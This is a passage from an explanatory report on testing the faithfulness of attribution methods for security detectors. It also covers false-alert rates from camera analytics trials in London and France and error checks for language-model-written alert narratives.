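These results show that impossible cases can change how a method is judged, but not which judgement is right. The new version of LIME also drew its samples differently, so the rules may not account for the whole change. The faithfulness test still replaced features with their averages, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure how often this breaks the rules, leaving that to future work. A case can also obey every rule and still never occur in real traffic.

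The objection is weak in the original download case because an employee could fetch 120 files at 02:10 from a new address. The output of 0.30 is therefore the detector's response to activity that could occur. If nobody could have produced the altered log, the tester can change related features together, as in a counterfactual explanation.

### Repeating the explanation

LIME and sampled versions of SHAP depend on random draws, so they can list different features for the same alert each time they run. Warnecke and colleagues explained the same inputs three times, using 500 altered copies of each input for LIME, and measured how much the top ten features overlapped between runs. On three of the four systems, the overlap was 45% to 48% for LIME and 26% to 44% for SHAP. On the fourth, where an input could have more than 500,000 features, they compared the top 50 and found overlaps of 4% for LIME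 and 0.7% for SHAP. More copies would probably have increased the overlap but taken longer.

Integrated gradients and LRP scored 100% for repeatability, but only because they involve no random draws. A program that always ranked the hour first would also score 100%. Repeatability can also depend on how the software makes its copies. In six of El-Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons, standard LIME gave the same top features every time, but the average overlap fell to 57.5% with the rule-abiding version.

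A stricter test changes the input slightly. A night with 479 files should get nearly the same explanation as one with 480, unless the detector scores them differently. If the detector has a cut-off at 480, a faithful explanation should change there, so the tester has to compare the scores as well as the explanations. The tester should also store each feature in the same form throughout. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites earlier evidence that SHAP is sensitive to how a feature is represented. That could include whether a time is recorded as an exact hour or only as "night".

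### Comparing methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used more than one attribution method on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree. They mostly described disagreement as a difference in the top features, their order or their direction, and 24 thought the importance values themselves weren't comparable between methods.

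This team also ran the comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite. It used four datasets, none of them about security. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both worked with the same regions of the picture, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and a related method, compared pixel by pixel, showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001. When the team showed people conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

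Results on security data are similar. On one network dataset, El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.14 between LIME and SHAP for the same neural network. They also tested DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's internal activity with its activity for a reference case. When they chose the reference in the same way for DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the correlation between the two methods exceeded 0.91 on three of the four datasets. Some of the agreement between methods therefore comes from shared choices and isn't independent confirmation.

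Some disagreements between explanation methods don't matter. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP agreed on the top three features for 91.4% of 500 high-risk cloud sessions. Most of the disagreements involved two features with nearly equal values, which an analyst could treat as tied. *XALIGN* (2026) notes that agreement makes a pattern less likely to be a product of one technique, but doesn't prove that the pattern is correct.

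Rerunning the detector without each disputed indicator is a better way to settle a serious disagreement between methods than counting how many support each list. In the download case, one method might rank the new addresses first and another the hour. The detector's score is 0.50 without the new addresses and 0.80 without the hour, so removing the addresses lowers it more.

### Randomising the detector

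An explanation method can produce a neat list of indicators that depends little on what the detector learned. If the detector is a neural network, a tester can check for this by replacing its learned weights with random numbers and explaining the same alerts again. If it is made of decision trees, the tester can shuffle the "attack" and "harmless" labels in the training data, train a new detector, and explain the alerts with that. Neither altered detector has learned anything useful about attacks, so its explanations should differ from the originals.

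If the volume still ranks first after randomisation, one possible reason is that integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from its reference value. The volume that night was far from normal, so it could rank high even for a network that had learned nothing, and the list would then reflect that night's data more than what the detector had learned.

Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can change when the detector changes and still be wrong about it. Neither Warnecke and colleagues nor the Estonian study described next used this test as a measure.

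### A test on alerts from a university SOC

The fullest test on real alerts is in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*. Kalakoti and colleagues used alerts that the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia collected over 60 days in early 2022. Suricata, the rule-based program described earlier, had raised the alerts, and people had labelled groups of them "important" or "irrelevant". The team trained a neural network on these labels, with 10,000 examples of each. It made 15 mistakes on 4,000 test examples.

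The explanations therefore concern why the network called an alert important. They don't explain why Suricata raised it, which depends on Suricata's rules.

The team explained 2,000 test examples with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and measured four qualities:

- **Faithfulness.** One measure removes random groups of features and correlates the sum of their attributions with the change in the output. Another, monotonicity, checks whether the output changes consistently as features are added in order of importance.
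- **Robustness.** This is the largest change in the explanation among very similar inputs with the same predicted label.
- **Complexity.** This is the entropy of the attributions, which is lower when a few features receive most of the weight.
- **Reliability.** This is the overlap with five features that the SOC's analysts had named as important. One measure counts how many of the five rank near the top, and the other calculates their share of the total attribution.

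| Average result | Better if | LIME | SHAP | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Largest change (robustness) | Lower | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.0008 |
| Complexity | Lower | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Analysts' features near the top | Higher | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
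| Analysts' features, share of total | Higher | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity, where integrated gradients was slightly better. If the team used natural logarithms, the complexity scores are equivalent to spreading weight evenly over about nine features for integrated gradients and about 21 for LIME, and even nine is a lot for first triage.

The faithfulness correlation is better evidence about ranking than about amounts. In the download case, the correlation between the Shapley values and the three falls is 0.99, although every value is smaller than the corresponding fall. The faithfulness correlation also varied widely between alerts, with a standard deviation of 0.27 for DeepLIFT and 0.38 for integrated gradients. The mean for integrated gradients was only 0.18, so its attributions must have had little or no relation to the output for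 many alerts.

"Reliability" here measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation would have scored badly if the network had ignored the analysts' five features. The share of the total is also hard to interpret, because DeepLIFT's average of 0.78 has a standard deviation of 25. A true share can't vary that much, but negative attributions can cancel positive ones, and dividing by a total near zero gives very large values.

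One of the five features, SCAS, is another algorithm's inference about whether a group of alerts is an outlier. An explanation that lists SCAS may be faithful to the network, but it gives the analyst one algorithm's inference as the reason for another's.

Kalakoti and colleagues see DeepLIFT as a potential first choice for this kind of alert. That is reasonable for this network and these alerts, but the best method varies between studies. Integrated gradients ranked first in Warnecke and colleagues' removal test and last in the Estonian correlations, while standard SHAP did best on average for El-Mahmoud and colleagues' neural networks. A company should therefore test methods on its own detector before choosing one.

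### What an attribution can't reveal

Suppose two download detectors return the same eight outputs, so their Shapley values are identical. With the hour and addresses held at that night's values, the first detector's score rises steadily between 120 and 480 files, while the second's peaks at 400 and is falling by 480. Ten fewer files than 480 would therefore lower the first score and raise the second, but the attribution is 0.46 for both detectors, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

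Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference from the reference score. The methods must also be linear, meaning that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. The theorem also assumes that some reference cases lie outside the range being studied. Finally, it assumes that the model could be any of a wide variety of functions, including ones made of straight-line pieces, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size.

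For any two ways a model might behave near the case, such as its output rising or falling with the number of files, the theorem's proof constructs two models that behave in those ways but give the feature the same attribution. Therefore, no test based only on the attribution can tell such behaviours apart better than guessing if it has to work for every model the assumptions allow.

A worst-case result like this may not hold for real detectors. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, none of them about security. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but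 not on images.

Despite the theorem, the attributions still show how the difference between the night's score of 0.91 and the reference score of 0.10 is divided among the features under a stated rule. If the detector is known to be linear, they also show how it responds to changes in those features. The gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in one feature.

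For larger changes, the dependable approach is to run the detector repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test for whether a model responds to one feature. It never reports a response that isn't there, and it finds a real one with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs, δ is how far the tester varies the feature, ε is the smallest response that counts, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs give a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can act together, and the team estimates that ten features would need about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. The download case is easier because file counts are whole numbers, so with the other features fixed, 361 runs cover every count from 120 to 480.

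### One alert and the whole detector

For a single alert, a tester can find which feature values would have prevented it and at what point the result would have changed. The tester can also repeat the explanation to check whether it gives the same list. These tests need the version of the detector that raised the alert, along with its settings and the baseline data it used at the time, because a retrained detector may give different results.

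An explanation method's general faithfulness has to be judged across many alerts, and the result may not carry over to other data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that SHAP broke a faithfulness condition at rates of 6% on house prices and 26% on wine quality. Randomisation also tests the method and the detector together, not one alert. A tester needs many explanations to find a quirk like the touchscreen feature, because any one of them might look like a harmless oddity. People can also manipulate explanations, so good average results don't guarantee that a particular list is faithful.

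Retraining can also change how a detector ranks its features overall. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when features are correlated, no ranking can match each trained version of a model, stay the same after retraining and put every pair of features in order, because equally good versions can rank such features in opposite ways. They recommend averaging importance over at least 25 trained versions and reporting features as tied where the data can't separate them. The proof concerns overall importance, so a SOC may see the file count and the gigabytes swap places in the detector's overall ranking after a monthly retraining even if the monitored staff haven't changed their behaviour.

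A company can run the broad tests whenever it installs or retrains a detector, and keep the removal test for alerts that might lead to a serious decision. Removing each of five listed features separately takes only five more runs, and gives the analyst results, such as "0.30 without the volume", that anyone with the same detector can check.

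## Camera alerts about behaviour

Explanations of camera alerts refer to people, bags and arms because nobody can check an alert by reading pixel values. The software has to infer these objects from the pixels before it can apply a label such as "aggression" or "loitering", and an error at any step can produce a false alert.

### From frames to a label

Suppose a camera in a station ticket hall films a man who waits for 16 minutes and then raises both arms. The camera records this as a series of still images, called frames. In a trial at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, 24 cameras each supplied 25 frames a second, so the software had to process 600 frames a second. Frames can go missing. Transport for London's final report, *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review*, describes a fault shortly before the launch in which a device sent about 4 million frames in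 ten minutes instead of the expected 330,000, overloading the computer until it was processing none.

A detector then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each person or object it finds, and adds a class such as "person" and a confidence score. Another model may estimate where the person's joints are. A simple rule for raised arms is that both wrists are higher in the image than both shoulders. The rule is exact, but it relies on estimated joint positions, and height in the image isn't the same as height in the room. If the man faces away from a camera near the ceiling and stretches his arms out level in front of him, his wrists can appear above his shoulders.

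To measure how long he stays, the software has to decide which boxes in successive frames belong to the same person. A common method divides the area that two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a box 50 pixels wide and 100 tall moves 10 pixels sideways, the shared area is 4,000 pixels and the total is 6,000, giving 0.67. The software might treat any result above 0.5 as the same person. In a busy hall, if one person stands in a spot for nine minutes and another takes their place for seven, the software can mistakenly link them and record a single stay of 16 minutes. If someone walks in front of the man, it may record his 16-minute stay as two stays of eight minutes.

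Next comes a rule or a classifier. For a rule, staff draw an area on the image and set a limit, which at Willesden Green was 15 minutes for the ticket hall. A classifier instead learns from short clips that people have labelled, for example as "fall" or "no fall", and it has no written condition that an operator could read. Either way, the alert gets a label, and the label usually goes further than the footage:

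| Label | What the footage can show | What the label adds |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering | A person in the same area for 15 minutes | The person has no good reason to be there |
| Aggression | A person with both arms raised | The person is hostile |
| Abandoned object | A bag with nobody beside it in view for a minute | The owner has left it behind |
| Fare evasion | Two people going through a gate together | One of them should have paid separately |
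| Person on the ground after a fall | A person lying or sitting on the floor | The person fell and may be hurt |

### What the operator can see

A clip is the most useful thing an alert can include, because the operator can use it to check everything in the middle column. The footage needed depends on the rule. For some of its triggers, TfL's system supplied three images taken one second apart. These can show someone climbing over a gate, but to check a 15-minute wait, an operator needs to see the person arrive and be able to tell that the same person is in the last frame.

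The bounding box shows which person or object the alert is about. In TfL's staged tests, boxes around people were green, and one turned red when a colleague fell to the floor. A confidence score is harder to use, partly because it may apply to only one step. A figure of 0.95 next to "loitering" may mean only that the detector scored the object 0.95 as a person, since loitering is measured with a timer, which has no confidence score. Showing the rule and the measurement would be clearer, such as "same tracked person in the ticket hall from 14:02 to 14:18, limit 15 minutes".

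Some systems show much less. A committee evaluated French camera software in a report available from Vie publique, the French government's information site, and found that operators received only the type of event. An alert could consist of a camera number, a time and the words "crowd movement", without indicating which part of the image had triggered it. The software could mark the event on the image while technicians were setting it up, but not during live use. The committee thought showing operators these marks might have made events easier to spot and false alerts easier to understand.

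RATP, which runs the Paris metro, was interested in having the box, but SNCF, the national railway company, preferred its staff to analyse the image without being influenced by the software. Both positions are reasonable, and a control room could show the plain image first and add the box when staff ask for it.

### Why a heat map shows where but not what

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a detector's score. One way to make it is to cover a small square of the image with grey, run the detector again, record how far the score falls, and repeat this across the whole image. A faster method for neural networks, called Grad-CAM, uses the grids of numbers that the network computes partway through its calculation. Each grid responds to some learned pattern, and the map is

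M = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th grid, and αₖ is the average gradient of the score with respect to the cells in that grid. Grids that raise the score therefore count more, and the method discards negative totals. The result is coarse because each cell covers many pixels. If a network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide, which may contain a person's whole hand and anything it holds.

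Even a perfectly sharp map would leave out the property that mattered, because a patch of image has a shape, a colour, a brightness and a texture all at once. Suppose a gun detector gives a score of 0.90 to a person holding a shiny bag, and the heat map highlights the hand. An engineer could edit the image and get these invented results:

| Image | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 |
| Glare removed from the bag | 0.86 |
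| Bag removed, hand in the same position | 0.81 |
| Bag kept, hand relaxed | 0.22 |

The detector responded mainly to the position of the hand. The heat map could not have shown this, because the glare, the bag and the fingers are all in the highlighted patch. The competing explanations of the Kenwood alert involved these same properties, so a heat map of that image would probably not have shown which was correct. As with log data, the altered cases have to be realistic.

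Tests in Cannes suggest hand and arm positions affect some gun detectors. During the 2024 film festival, the city's software raised many false gun alerts over body movements, including an outstretched arm and a person scratching their nose. It also missed some guns that police officers were carrying close to their bodies. Bag straps and pushchairs still caused false alerts in later tests.

Heat maps also need the randomisation test from the previous section. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some popular methods failed it, though Grad-CAM passed. The methods that failed largely traced edges in the image, which can look convincing because people and objects have clear outlines.

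A heat map can explain only part of an alert that depends on a timer. It may show which pixels led the detector to output "person", but the "loitering" label came from the tracking, the area that staff drew and the time limit they set.

### The Willesden Green trial

TfL's trial ran from October 2022 to the end of September 2023. TfL began with 77 possible uses and chose 11, ranging from crowd counts to fare evasion. The system produced over 44,000 alerts. More than 26,000 concerned fare evasion, so many that TfL had the software acknowledge them automatically. Station supervisors received over 19,000 alerts about other matters, an average of 55 a day.

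| Category | Alerts | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 | Following someone through a gate; jumping over, crawling under or pushing it |
| Unauthorised access | Over 7,000 | Gates at the ends of platforms (62%) and gates to unused platforms (38%) |
| Safeguarding | Over 4,500 | Over the yellow line (2,194); long stay on a bench (1,953); loitering in a safeguarding area (433) |
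| Crime and anti-social behaviour | 720 | Bikes and e-scooters (644); raised arms (66); weapons (6); smoking and vaping (4) |
| Stranded customers | 127 | Unable to get through the gates or use the stairs |
| Unattended items | 76 | Bags and packages |
| Wheelchairs | 59 | A wheelchair in a station without a lift |

These figures include alerts from staged tests, so they don't show how often the events really happened. For example, all six weapons alerts probably came from the tests, because a police officer carried a machete and a handgun through the station while it was closed, and TfL reports no weapons incidents during the trial.

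The category names can also mislead readers about how dangerous a station is. Of the 720 alerts the cameras raised for crime and anti-social behaviour, 89% were for bikes and scooters. The software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL eventually switched that trigger off.

TfL originally wanted to detect aggression but couldn't, partly because of the training data this would have needed. It changed the trigger to raised arms, which it called "common behaviour linked to acts of aggression". This meant that staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise their arms to alert the supervisor. It also made the label less reliable as a description of the person in the picture. PoliticsHome's *Test tube* gives surrender as an example of why people raise their arms in violent situations, and notes that the trigger sometimes led to false positives. The person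 with raised arms may be the attacker, the victim, an employee asking for help or someone waving to a friend.

Nobody reported any workplace violence at the station during the trial, so the 66 alerts can't show how well raised arms indicate aggression. TfL nevertheless kept the name "Arms raised, acts of aggression" in its list of triggers. If the alert had read "person with both arms raised", the supervisor would have known what to look for, with no suggestion of who was at fault.

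Supervisors could mark an alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required, which was for harmless triggers. For example, the software correctly detected train drivers going through the platform-end gates after emptying a train, but this happened so often that TfL removed one gate from the system. The litter detector was also very accurate, but its reports of newspapers and paper cups annoyed staff, so TfL switched it off.

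Staff didn't always separate benign triggers from detection errors. The fare evasion software correctly detected pairs of people going through a gate together, but many were parents with children. TfL marked these alerts as "invalid" and then excluded anyone shorter than the gate. The detections were valid by TfL's own definitions, and the mistake was interpreting them as fare evasion.

Staff acknowledged over 60% of the alerts that supervisors received, sometimes hours or days later. This figure doesn't measure how many of the alerts were correct. TfL later set the software to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour without a response.

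### Results by type of event in France

A law of May 2023 allowed French authorities to test camera software at large sporting and cultural events, including the 2024 Olympics. A Sénat summary lists the eight situations that a decree permitted the software to detect: abandoned objects, weapons, travel in the wrong direction, entry to a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires. By the end of 2024, operators had used the software at 33 events and on about 800 cameras. Most operators used software from Wintics, and Cannes used a system from Videtics.

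The evaluation committee's report, which became public in January 2025, includes these counts from the operators. The percentages are the share of alerts that were false:

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Entry to a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
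| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 (67%) |
| Crowd density | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Crowd density | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Crowd movement | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |

The software performed best on events close to what a camera can show, such as a person's position or direction. It still made errors on these events because the image is flat. The head and chest of a person standing on a platform can appear to be over the track, so the software reported an intrusion. Branches, animals and insects also set off intrusion alerts at one outdoor site.

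"Abandoned" is harder to detect because it depends on the relationship between a bag and its owner. The software lost track of owners who were out of frame, sitting down or wearing clothes that matched the floor. It also missed abandoned bags when a stranger stood next to them. Of 168 false alerts at SNCF's stations during the Olympics, 94 involved station furniture and 35 involved puddles, reflections or lighting. The committee was more concerned that the software sometimes classified people who were sitting or standing still, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects.

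The software detected fires and people on the ground very poorly. It mistook car headlights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls after early tests because the software confused people with any object of a similar size. In Cannes, it mistook a pavement for a person. Only Cannes tested gun detection, which improved once the cameras were lower and better configured. The city checked only one alert on site and found an unsharpened sword that someone had won at a funfair.

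The committee used the term "operational false positives" for alerts with benign triggers, such as a maintenance worker on the tracks. RATP counted 1,569 correct alerts during the Olympics, but only 14 of them, less than 1%, were relevant to its operations. The committee attributed this partly to the exceptional number of police and staff already on site, so the share might be higher on an ordinary day.

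The table also can't show how many events the software missed. To find out, someone would have to watch all the footage or stage events, and the operators rarely did either. Some of the low error rates reflect cautious settings. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no alerts of that type during the Olympics, and operators often limited density alerts to groups of more than ten people with a density above five people per square metre.

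The committee and La Quadrature du Net, a French group that campaigns against the technology, disagree about whether the software analyses behaviour. The committee wrote that the software analysed neither behaviour nor emotion and only reported risky situations. The group's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes it as analysing behaviour to find people who might be "suspicious". The committee's description is too narrow, because walking the wrong way is behaviour in the ordinary sense. But none of the eight event types requires the software to infer a motive, and the suspicion comes from whoever treats the event as a sign of a motive.

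France has since extended the experiment twice. The original version ended on 31 March 2025, and a law of 20 March 2026 authorised the experiment until the end of 2027, according to K/Bidi and Faucillon's *Amendement N°CL513* (2026). In July 2026, the National Assembly adopted the government's proposal to continue until 31 December 2030. Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) also extended the experiment to political events such as summits, and to buildings and public places at particular risk. The Constitutional Council upheld nearly all of the resulting law that summer. According to La Quadrature du Net, the final version leaves out a proposal to legalise software that analyses shoppers' movements in supermarkets.

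The government argued that it would learn more about the technology from more varied and frequent use. Opponents pointed to the first results, which K/Bidi and Faucillon called "very mixed". *Sous-amendement N°1091* (Vicot, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) cited the headlights and the homeless people in an unsuccessful attempt to keep the 2027 end date. The committee did find that operators got better at configuring the system over time, which supports longer trials. But longer trials won't show what share of events the system misses unless operators also start checking footage that produced no alert.

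### Whether the indicator means anything

A detector can correctly identify what a person did even when the action is weak evidence of a threat. The best-known review of this problem concerns human observers rather than software. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) employed thousands of officers to watch airport passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Its indicators included how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. *Aviation Security* (2017), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined all 178 sources that the TSA cited in support of its 36 indicators.

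GAO counted a source as valid evidence only if it was original research that met accepted standards and applied to the specific indicator. News articles, opinion pieces, presentations, screenshots of medical websites and similar material made up 137 of the sources. Another 21 discussed research without presenting any of their own. Of the 20 original studies, five fell short of accepted standards and 12 didn't apply to the indicators they were supposed to support. The remaining three were valid and supported eight indicators, seven of them with one source each. The other 28 indicators had no valid evidence.

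The 28 indicators may still be useful, since the review found a lack of valid studies, not studies showing no effect. The review also didn't test any software. But replacing the officer with a camera doesn't supply the missing evidence, because measuring more accurately how wide someone's eyes are open doesn't show that wide eyes indicate a threat.

A calculation shows how the indicator limits the detector. Suppose that people raise their arms in 40% of violent encounters at a station and 2% of harmless ones. Perfect detection of raised arms would then multiply the odds of violence by 20. If software detects 95% of raised arms and wrongly reports them in 1% of other encounters, the alert multiplies the odds by

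(0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.01) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 13

Better software can raise this ratio to 20 but no higher. If one encounter in 10,000 is violent, only about one in 500 alerts would come from a violent encounter, even if the software detected raised arms perfectly. If people raised their arms equally often in violent and non-violent encounters, an alert would be no evidence of violence, however accurate the software was.

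The problem is much smaller when the detected event is itself the danger. A person on a railway track is at risk whatever their intentions, so the software only has to locate them correctly. TfL's safeguarding triggers fall in between. TfL based some of its time limits on behaviour before earlier suicide attempts on its network, which is better than guessing. But setting a limit also requires evidence of how often other passengers do the same thing, and the 1,953 alerts about people sitting on benches suggest that it is common.

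### Descriptions written by vision-language models

A vision-language model generates text in response to images and a written prompt. In a camera system, software selects frames from a clip and converts them into numbers that the model can process together with the prompt. The model then generates a description one piece of text at a time, each based on the images and the text so far. An operator can ask about events that no separate detector was trained to find, and the description is easier to read than a bounding box and a confidence score.

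Fluent descriptions can combine all four levels of statement in one sentence, as in this invented example: "A man shouts aggressively at a member of staff and raises his arms to strike." The raised arms may be visible. "Member of staff" is an inference, perhaps from a uniform, and "aggressively" and "to strike" are interpretations. If the camera has no microphone, as at Willesden Green, "shouts" can't come from the recording. The model may have added it because people who raise their arms in an argument often shout too.

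In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced one of several measures of invented details. It is the percentage of objects mentioned in a description that aren't in the image. If a description mentions five objects and one is invented, the result is 20%. An invented bench counts the same as an invented knife, so a security team would need to count serious errors separately. The measure also doesn't cover invented actions or motives.

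In 2023, Li and colleagues instead asked models yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a chair in the image. Models made more mistakes about absent objects that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. This is worrying for security footage, where a hand at the hip or a mask might make a weapon seem likely. The models tested are old, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones, but a company can repeat the test on footage from its own cameras with questions about knives, guns and falls.

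Detecting unusual events is a separate task from describing them accurately. In 2024, Zanella and colleagues used one model to describe frames from surveillance videos and a language model to score how abnormal the descriptions were. On a public collection of crime footage, the method ranked a random abnormal frame above a random normal one about 80% of the time, without training on that task. A system can rank a frame correctly but describe it wrongly, or the reverse, so a maker's figure for one task doesn't support a claim about the other.

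The French committee predicted that systems of this type would "certainly" be very effective technically, though difficult to regulate. The experiment didn't test them. The committee did find that ordinary detectors performed differently in stations than in the laboratory, which is a reason to wait for results from real cameras.

An operator can check a description by comparing each claim with the clip. An engineer can also remove the frames with the raised arms and ask for a new description. If "aggressively" remains, the raised arms weren't necessary for that word. If the model is asked why it wrote "aggressively", its answer needs the same checks.

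## Explanations written by language models

A language model can turn a log or account alert into a paragraph that an analyst can read in seconds, much as a vision-language model does for footage. How well the paragraph explains the alert depends on which system made the decision. If a separate detector raised the alert, the language model has to reconstruct the reason afterwards unless it receives the detector's inputs, score and attributions. In other systems, the language model searches the logs itself and decides whether to dismiss or escalate the alert. The same model then produces both the verdict and the reasons, but the reasons may omit whatever changed the verdict.

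### Explaining another detector's alert

In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 records of network connections from a public dataset. They told the models that a detector had flagged each connection as malicious and asked for an explanation that cited specific values. The prompt contained no score or attribution, so the models had no information about what the detector had computed. Its wording also invited only arguments that the connection was malicious.

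One record describes a web connection that carried 1,247 bytes one way and 2,406 the other. GPT-4 listed eight suspicious indicators, starting with a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, or about 71 minutes, which it linked to data theft and remote control. But the same record gives the duration in each direction as 47 milliseconds, and its data rates also fit 47 milliseconds. The long duration is almost certainly a counter error, because a 32-bit counter of microseconds resets at about 4,294,967 milliseconds, 47 more than the recorded value. GPT-4 copied the number correctly but based its argument on a 71-minute connection that probably never happened.

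Houssel and colleagues then expanded the prompt with definitions of the fields, protocol names, the location and reputation of the addresses, and earlier connections between them. Two experts judged the explanations of 50 malicious connections and counted an explanation as correct only if every argument in it was sound.

| Model and prompt | Every argument correct | Values used consistently | No invented facts |
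|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, basic | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3, with context | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, basic | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, with context | 80% | 100% | 92% |

Both models are old, so current ones would probably do better. The gains from added context are a good reason to supply it, but the experts judged whether the arguments made sense of the traffic, not whether the detector had used them. An address with a bad reputation may be strong evidence of an attack even if it played no part in the alert, as Houssel and colleagues acknowledge. Even with the context, GPT-4 treated the 71 minutes as suspicious. The experts may have accepted this, because the paper's example of a factual error is converting a nearly identical duration to 43 minutes "instead of the actual 71 minutes". The test also left out false alarms, so it can't show how readily the models would argue that a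 harmless connection was an attack.

A better design gives the language model the detector's own outputs. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes such a design for finding money mules, people who move stolen money through their accounts. The software calculates exact SHAP values for 280 features and gives the model the ten largest, each with the feature's name, value, contribution and direction. The prompt requires the model to name the features behind each red flag. In the download case, one line of this input might read "new address range, yes, 0.26, raises the score".

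*ExAI5G* (2026) measured how well three language models kept to such a list. They scored 0.99, 0.98 and 0.91, where 1 means the text always gave the direction of each feature's influence correctly. The test covered only 20 cases, but it suggests that copying an attribution into prose is fairly easy. However, the prose is only as faithful to the detector as the attribution, so if the software compared the night with the wrong reference case, even a perfect summary would repeat the mistake.

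### Four errors in a narrative

Suppose that a language model writes about the download case with access to the company's other logs and its calendar of technical changes. It could make four different errors:

| Error | Sentence in the narrative | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | "The account compressed the files into an archive." | No entry records any compression |
| True event that the detector never used | "The detector raised the alert because of two failed logins at 02:07." | The logins failed, but the detector's only features were volume, hour and address range |
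| Omitted innocent explanation | "The account connected from addresses it had never used." | True, but the calendar shows that staff moved to a new VPN with these addresses that week |
| Wording stronger than the evidence | "The employee stole 480 files." | The store delivered 480 files to sessions of this account |

An analyst can catch the first error by searching the log. The second would look correct in that search, because the log does contain the failed logins, so the analyst needs the detector's list of features to catch it.

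The third error is the hardest to notice because every sentence in the narrative is true. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often omitted key details and introduced factual errors, while summaries that people helped to write were more reliable.

*SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a realistic example of the fourth error. A web application logs a request containing a command to print the computer's list of user accounts, along with a status code meaning that the server answered normally. These entries show only that the request arrived and the server replied. Claiming that the attacker obtained the list would also require an entry from the computer itself showing that the command ran, and a network record of a reply that looks like the list.

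### Checking each claim against the log

A security team can reduce these errors with a series of checks:

1. The software gives the model structured evidence. This includes numbered log entries, the detector's features, score, threshold and attributions, and any relevant records of planned changes.
2. The prompt requires an identifier for every factual claim. No single entry contains a count such as 480, so the identifier for a count has to point to a saved query.
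3. A separate program splits the text into claims and looks up each identifier in the original log. It compares the account, time, action and number, because a sentence can cite a real entry and misreport it.
4. The program marks unsupported sentences, and the model rewrites them or the software removes them.
5. The software labels the text as generated, and keeps the label attached when someone copies the text into a ticket or message.

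For the download case, the results might look like this:

| Sentence | Evidence cited | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| "The account downloaded 480 files from 02:10." | Saved count | The query returns 480 again |
| "The account had not used these addresses in the previous 180 days." | Saved search | The search finds no earlier use |
| "The account compressed the files." | Entry 212 | Unsupported: entry 212 records a download |
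| "The employee stole the files." | Entries 1 to 480 | The entries exist, but none records who was at the keyboard or why |

The last row shows why step 3 has to compare the content as well as the identifier. A program that checked only whether the entries exist would count 480 of them as support for the accusation of theft.

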